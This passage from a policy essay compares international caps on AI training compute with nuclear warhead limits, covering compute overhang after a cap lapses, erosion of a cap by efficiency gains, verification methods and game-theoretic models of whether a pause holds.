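| The largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months | 3.3-fold | 380-fold |
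| Frontier training compute keeps its growth rate since 2020 | 5-fold | 3,125-fold |

The first row covers the case where companies keep annual chip spending at its level from the year before the cap, retire no chips, and get 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, as they have since 2023. The overhang would therefore be considerable even if spending did not grow.

The doubling time for the largest site, also from Epoch AI, is probably the most relevant to a single training run, but the trend goes back only to August 2024. The trend in the last row is the least likely to continue, because developers have increased training compute partly by making training runs longer, and about nine months is the practical limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. They could run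 out of room to expand this way within a few years, and total spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year.

A cap on training compute would probably slow chip purchases, since companies buy some of their chips for training, but it would not stop them. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and much of the rest went to work such as recommending videos and running smaller models. Demand for those uses would continue, and developers could later use some of the chips for training.

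A training run 98 times as large would not make a model 98 times as capable. Training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year. At that pace, a 98-fold increase takes a little under three years, but a developer could make it in a single run.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could lead to very fast progress once an international agreement ends, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this risk among the ways a pause could backfire. An expiry date would make the risk worse because it would free every developer on the same day. Each would have reason to start its largest training run immediately, in case the others did.

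*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also gives a counterargument. In its mathematical model, a pause prolongs people's exposure to the AI already in use. But computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so development then moves faster through the later, more dangerous stages, which shortens people's exposure to each. In the model's main scenario, the two effects cancel out if the pause begins 12.8 months into the final run-up to AI that surpasses human experts. Pausing earlier lowers the total risk, and pausing later raises it.

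This result depends on the assumption that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. That seems doubtful, because safety testing and legislation do not become ten times faster when AI progress does. If the danger rises more steeply than speed, catching up quickly could add risk even after an early pause.

There are practical reasons to expect a slower jump. Many of the chips would be in use serving customers, and a developer might hesitate to commit them for months to a run 98 times larger than any it had tried. It would probably train some models of intermediate size first. But a developer that feared a rival was about to make the full jump might skip them.

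The parties could reduce the overhang by raising the cap in stages, as Finke envisages, instead of letting it lapse. Two tenfold increases a year apart would release most of a 98-fold overhang and leave time to test the models trained after the first increase. The original agreement would have to include this schedule, because the parties would have no obligation to scale up gradually once the cap expired.

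### How better algorithms erode a cap

A given warhead was about as destructive in 2012 as in 2002, so a limit of 2,200 deployed warheads would have allowed about the same destructive power in both years. But a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows more capable models every year as training becomes more efficient.

The speed of this change is very uncertain. The common estimate is that efficiency triples each year, but a writer in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates a gain of about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure.

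Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their proposed limit, to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. A developer could match R1 within the limit about 15 months after R1's release if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after about seven months if it improves tenfold. At either rate, the limit would already allow a model as good as R1. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching that model within the limit would take nearly six years at the threefold rate and less than three at the tenfold rate.

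These figures are extrapolated from years when training runs were growing, and a cap would stop that growth. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In one comparison in the Epoch AI newsletter, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Part of what researchers measure as steady invention may therefore be the growing benefit of a few old inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if training compute had not increased.

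Better training data also accounts for much of the improvement, and some of that data comes from larger models. A small model can learn from a large one's output with a fraction of the usual training compute. Under a cap, developers could still train small models on the output of the large models they already had, but they could not train new large ones.

Researchers also disagree about how much compute the search for new methods requires. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows that progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) instead estimates how many of a list of past innovations researchers could have developed under various compute limits. It finds that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic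 progress dramatically.

The two papers are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a cap on the size of each training run does not limit the number of small runs. A company could use its growing stock of chips for thousands of permitted experiments. The cap would probably prevent the gains that appear only at large scale but leave many of the others, so it would keep eroding, though more slowly than past trends suggest. The erosion could speed up again if AI systems did more of the research.

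The closest nuclear parallel to a limit on training compute is the SALT I freeze, which limited launchers while both sides fitted their missiles with more warheads. But a missile can carry only a limited number of warheads, and each side could follow the other's flight tests. Nobody knows how far training efficiency can improve, and a developer can keep a new method secret.

The parties could lower the cap every year to keep pace. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, divided by three each year, would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. At the rate assumed above, 1,000 H100s need a month to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but four could reach the lower cap in the same time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes more generally that inspectors must either monitor more and more of the world's compute or begin with a large share of it. Inspectors verifying a warhead limit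 don't face this burden, because they can keep counting the same objects at the same bases.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI tracks their construction and power use from satellite images and building permits, without any government's cooperation. A site that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. If a country needed new sites of that size to exceed a cap, its rivals would have ample warning.

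The supply of chips is also fairly easy to follow because so few companies make them, though some chips escape notice. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade records for 2024 and 2025 consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, in violation of American export controls. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 H100s. The Chinese government may be well aware of these chips, but an international inspector would have to find them.

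Outsiders cannot see what the chips inside a data centre are doing, just as they cannot see the warheads inside a missile. A satellite can show that a data centre is in heavy use, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, or how many operations a training run has used. Outsiders also could not directly observe improvements in training methods or copies of a finished model.

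How much hidden chips matter depends on the level of the cap. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. A government that hid one in a thousand would have 20,000, whereas hiding one warhead in a thousand from a stockpile of 4,000 would leave it with four. The 20,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours, but they would need nearly five months to reach 10²⁶ and about four years to reach 10²⁷. A high cap is therefore much easier to check from outside than a low one, but it also restricts less training.

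### Monitoring and secrets

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

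| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear materials: states accept close inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: agreements nearly always fail |

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the worst group, because military and civilian systems look alike and both will be everywhere. A compute cap would avoid part of this problem because it would apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was military. They would still have to tell training from ordinary use and measure the size of each run.

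The cap would not remove the problem of integration, because the same data centre may serve companies, scientists, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology because they are as visible as industrial plants but full of unrelated secrets. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how a company organises its research, where a country's computing system is weakest and how quickly the country could mobilise. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off for weapons.

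Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to check how a country uses its chips. Three rely on equipment:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they do.
- Devices on the cables between chips could compare the data passing through with the work the operator declared.
- Power meters and other sensors could show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity at a site, while trusted computers repeat samples of it.

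The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each of the six could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so using several would protect against the failure of any one. Governments could start the programmes that rely on people fairly soon, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. States could probably get round the equipment until researchers make substantial progress on it.

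These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they suit a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. They suit a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP less well, because 1,000 chips could reach it in a month and 100,000 in a working day.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure of the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START I and New START, although weaker, earlier systems missed serious violations. Each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one, which suggests that governments should begin with limited monitoring of chips and expand it later. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

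However, AI may not allow as much time. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) points out that chemical-weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Staffing would also be a problem, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

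Daley adds that better technology does not necessarily make agreement easier. AI can help inspectors detect a banned training run, but it can also help them extract secrets from the same data. The inspected state may then share less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads its rival to demand more access. Daley proposes designing monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a state has complied, and letting that state check what the equipment collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of secret information in a few narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this approach would work against a determined government.

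Governments would also have to decide how much doubt they could accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

### Could an unverified cap hold?

The Moscow Treaty did without its own verification because neither party wanted more warheads than it allowed. But a country might gain a great deal from a secret training run if a lead in AI proved decisive.

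*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause but only 1.0 if both race, because racing is expensive and makes a catastrophe more likely. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses receives 3.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses, so the pause collapses.

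Monitoring can rescue it. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret advance, and w the number of months in which the other country can still respond. A country caught in time falls back to the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating then does not pay if

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

This corresponds to a 32 percent chance of detection in time, so monitoring can deter cheating without being very reliable. But each country gains 1.5 from the pause and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, this limits m to at most 0.056, so w must be at least 6.9 months.

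But w shrinks during the pause because computing capacity keeps growing, so a follower that starts to cheat later catches up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls below 6.9 months in month 19, and from then on the agreement can no longer hold. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about month 32, while doubling the cost would rule it out from the start. The overhang therefore weakens an agreement well before it expires, and a five-year cap would run past all of these dates.

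Gan's numbers are illustrative, and some are pessimistic. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, while Epoch AI's figure for new chips is nine months. Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the same scenario a leader that waited out a three-year pause would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts.

The agreement becomes more fragile as the value of strategic control rises. Gan sets this value at 4. If it were 10 and everything else stayed the same, the countries would need at least 8.7 months to respond, and the agreement would fail before the end of its first year. Daley doubts that a country in the lead would join such an agreement. If a lead is lasting and decisive, monitoring helps the country behind and takes away the leader's advantage.

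Fear of the technology could instead help an unverified cap hold. Gan assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone. If that chance were above 34 percent, a secret advance would have a lower payoff than the 2.5 from a joint pause, and neither country would want to cheat while its rival was complying. The cap could then hold for the same reason the Moscow Treaty did. But each country would still do better to race if its rival was racing, so each government would have to be confident that the other shared its fear. Satellites cannot detect that fear, and the American and Chinese responses to calls for a slower pace in 2026 give little sign of it.

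An unverified cap on training compute looks workable only if both governments already want to stay below it, or if it is high enough that breaking it would require a huge, visible site. A low cap without inspections would probably fail between rivals who think a lead may be decisive.

| Feature | Warhead limits | Compute caps |
|---|---|---|
| What stays in place | Stored warheads and missiles with spare room | Chips, most of them still running existing models |
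| Time needed to exceed the limit | Days for bombers, many months for submarines | With 100,000 H100s, seven hours for 10²⁴ FLOP and 29 days for 10²⁶ |
| After a return to compliance | The extra warheads are back in storage | The trained model and its copies remain |
| Unused capacity after five years | Changes slowly, with the production of missiles and warheads | Grows about 13-fold with flat spending, 98-fold or more on current trends |
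| Meaning of the limit over time | Nearly constant | Weaker each year as training becomes more efficient |
| Gain from a small violation | Slight when both sides have large forces | Possibly large if a lead is decisive |
| Visible from outside | Silos, submarines and bombers | Buildings, power use and much of the chip supply |
| Hidden from outside | The number of warheads on each missile | The purpose and size of a training run, new methods, copies of models |
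| Inspection methods | Proven over decades | Equipment unfinished; interviews and whistleblower programmes available sooner |
| Secrets at risk during inspections | Mainly military | Military, commercial and scientific |
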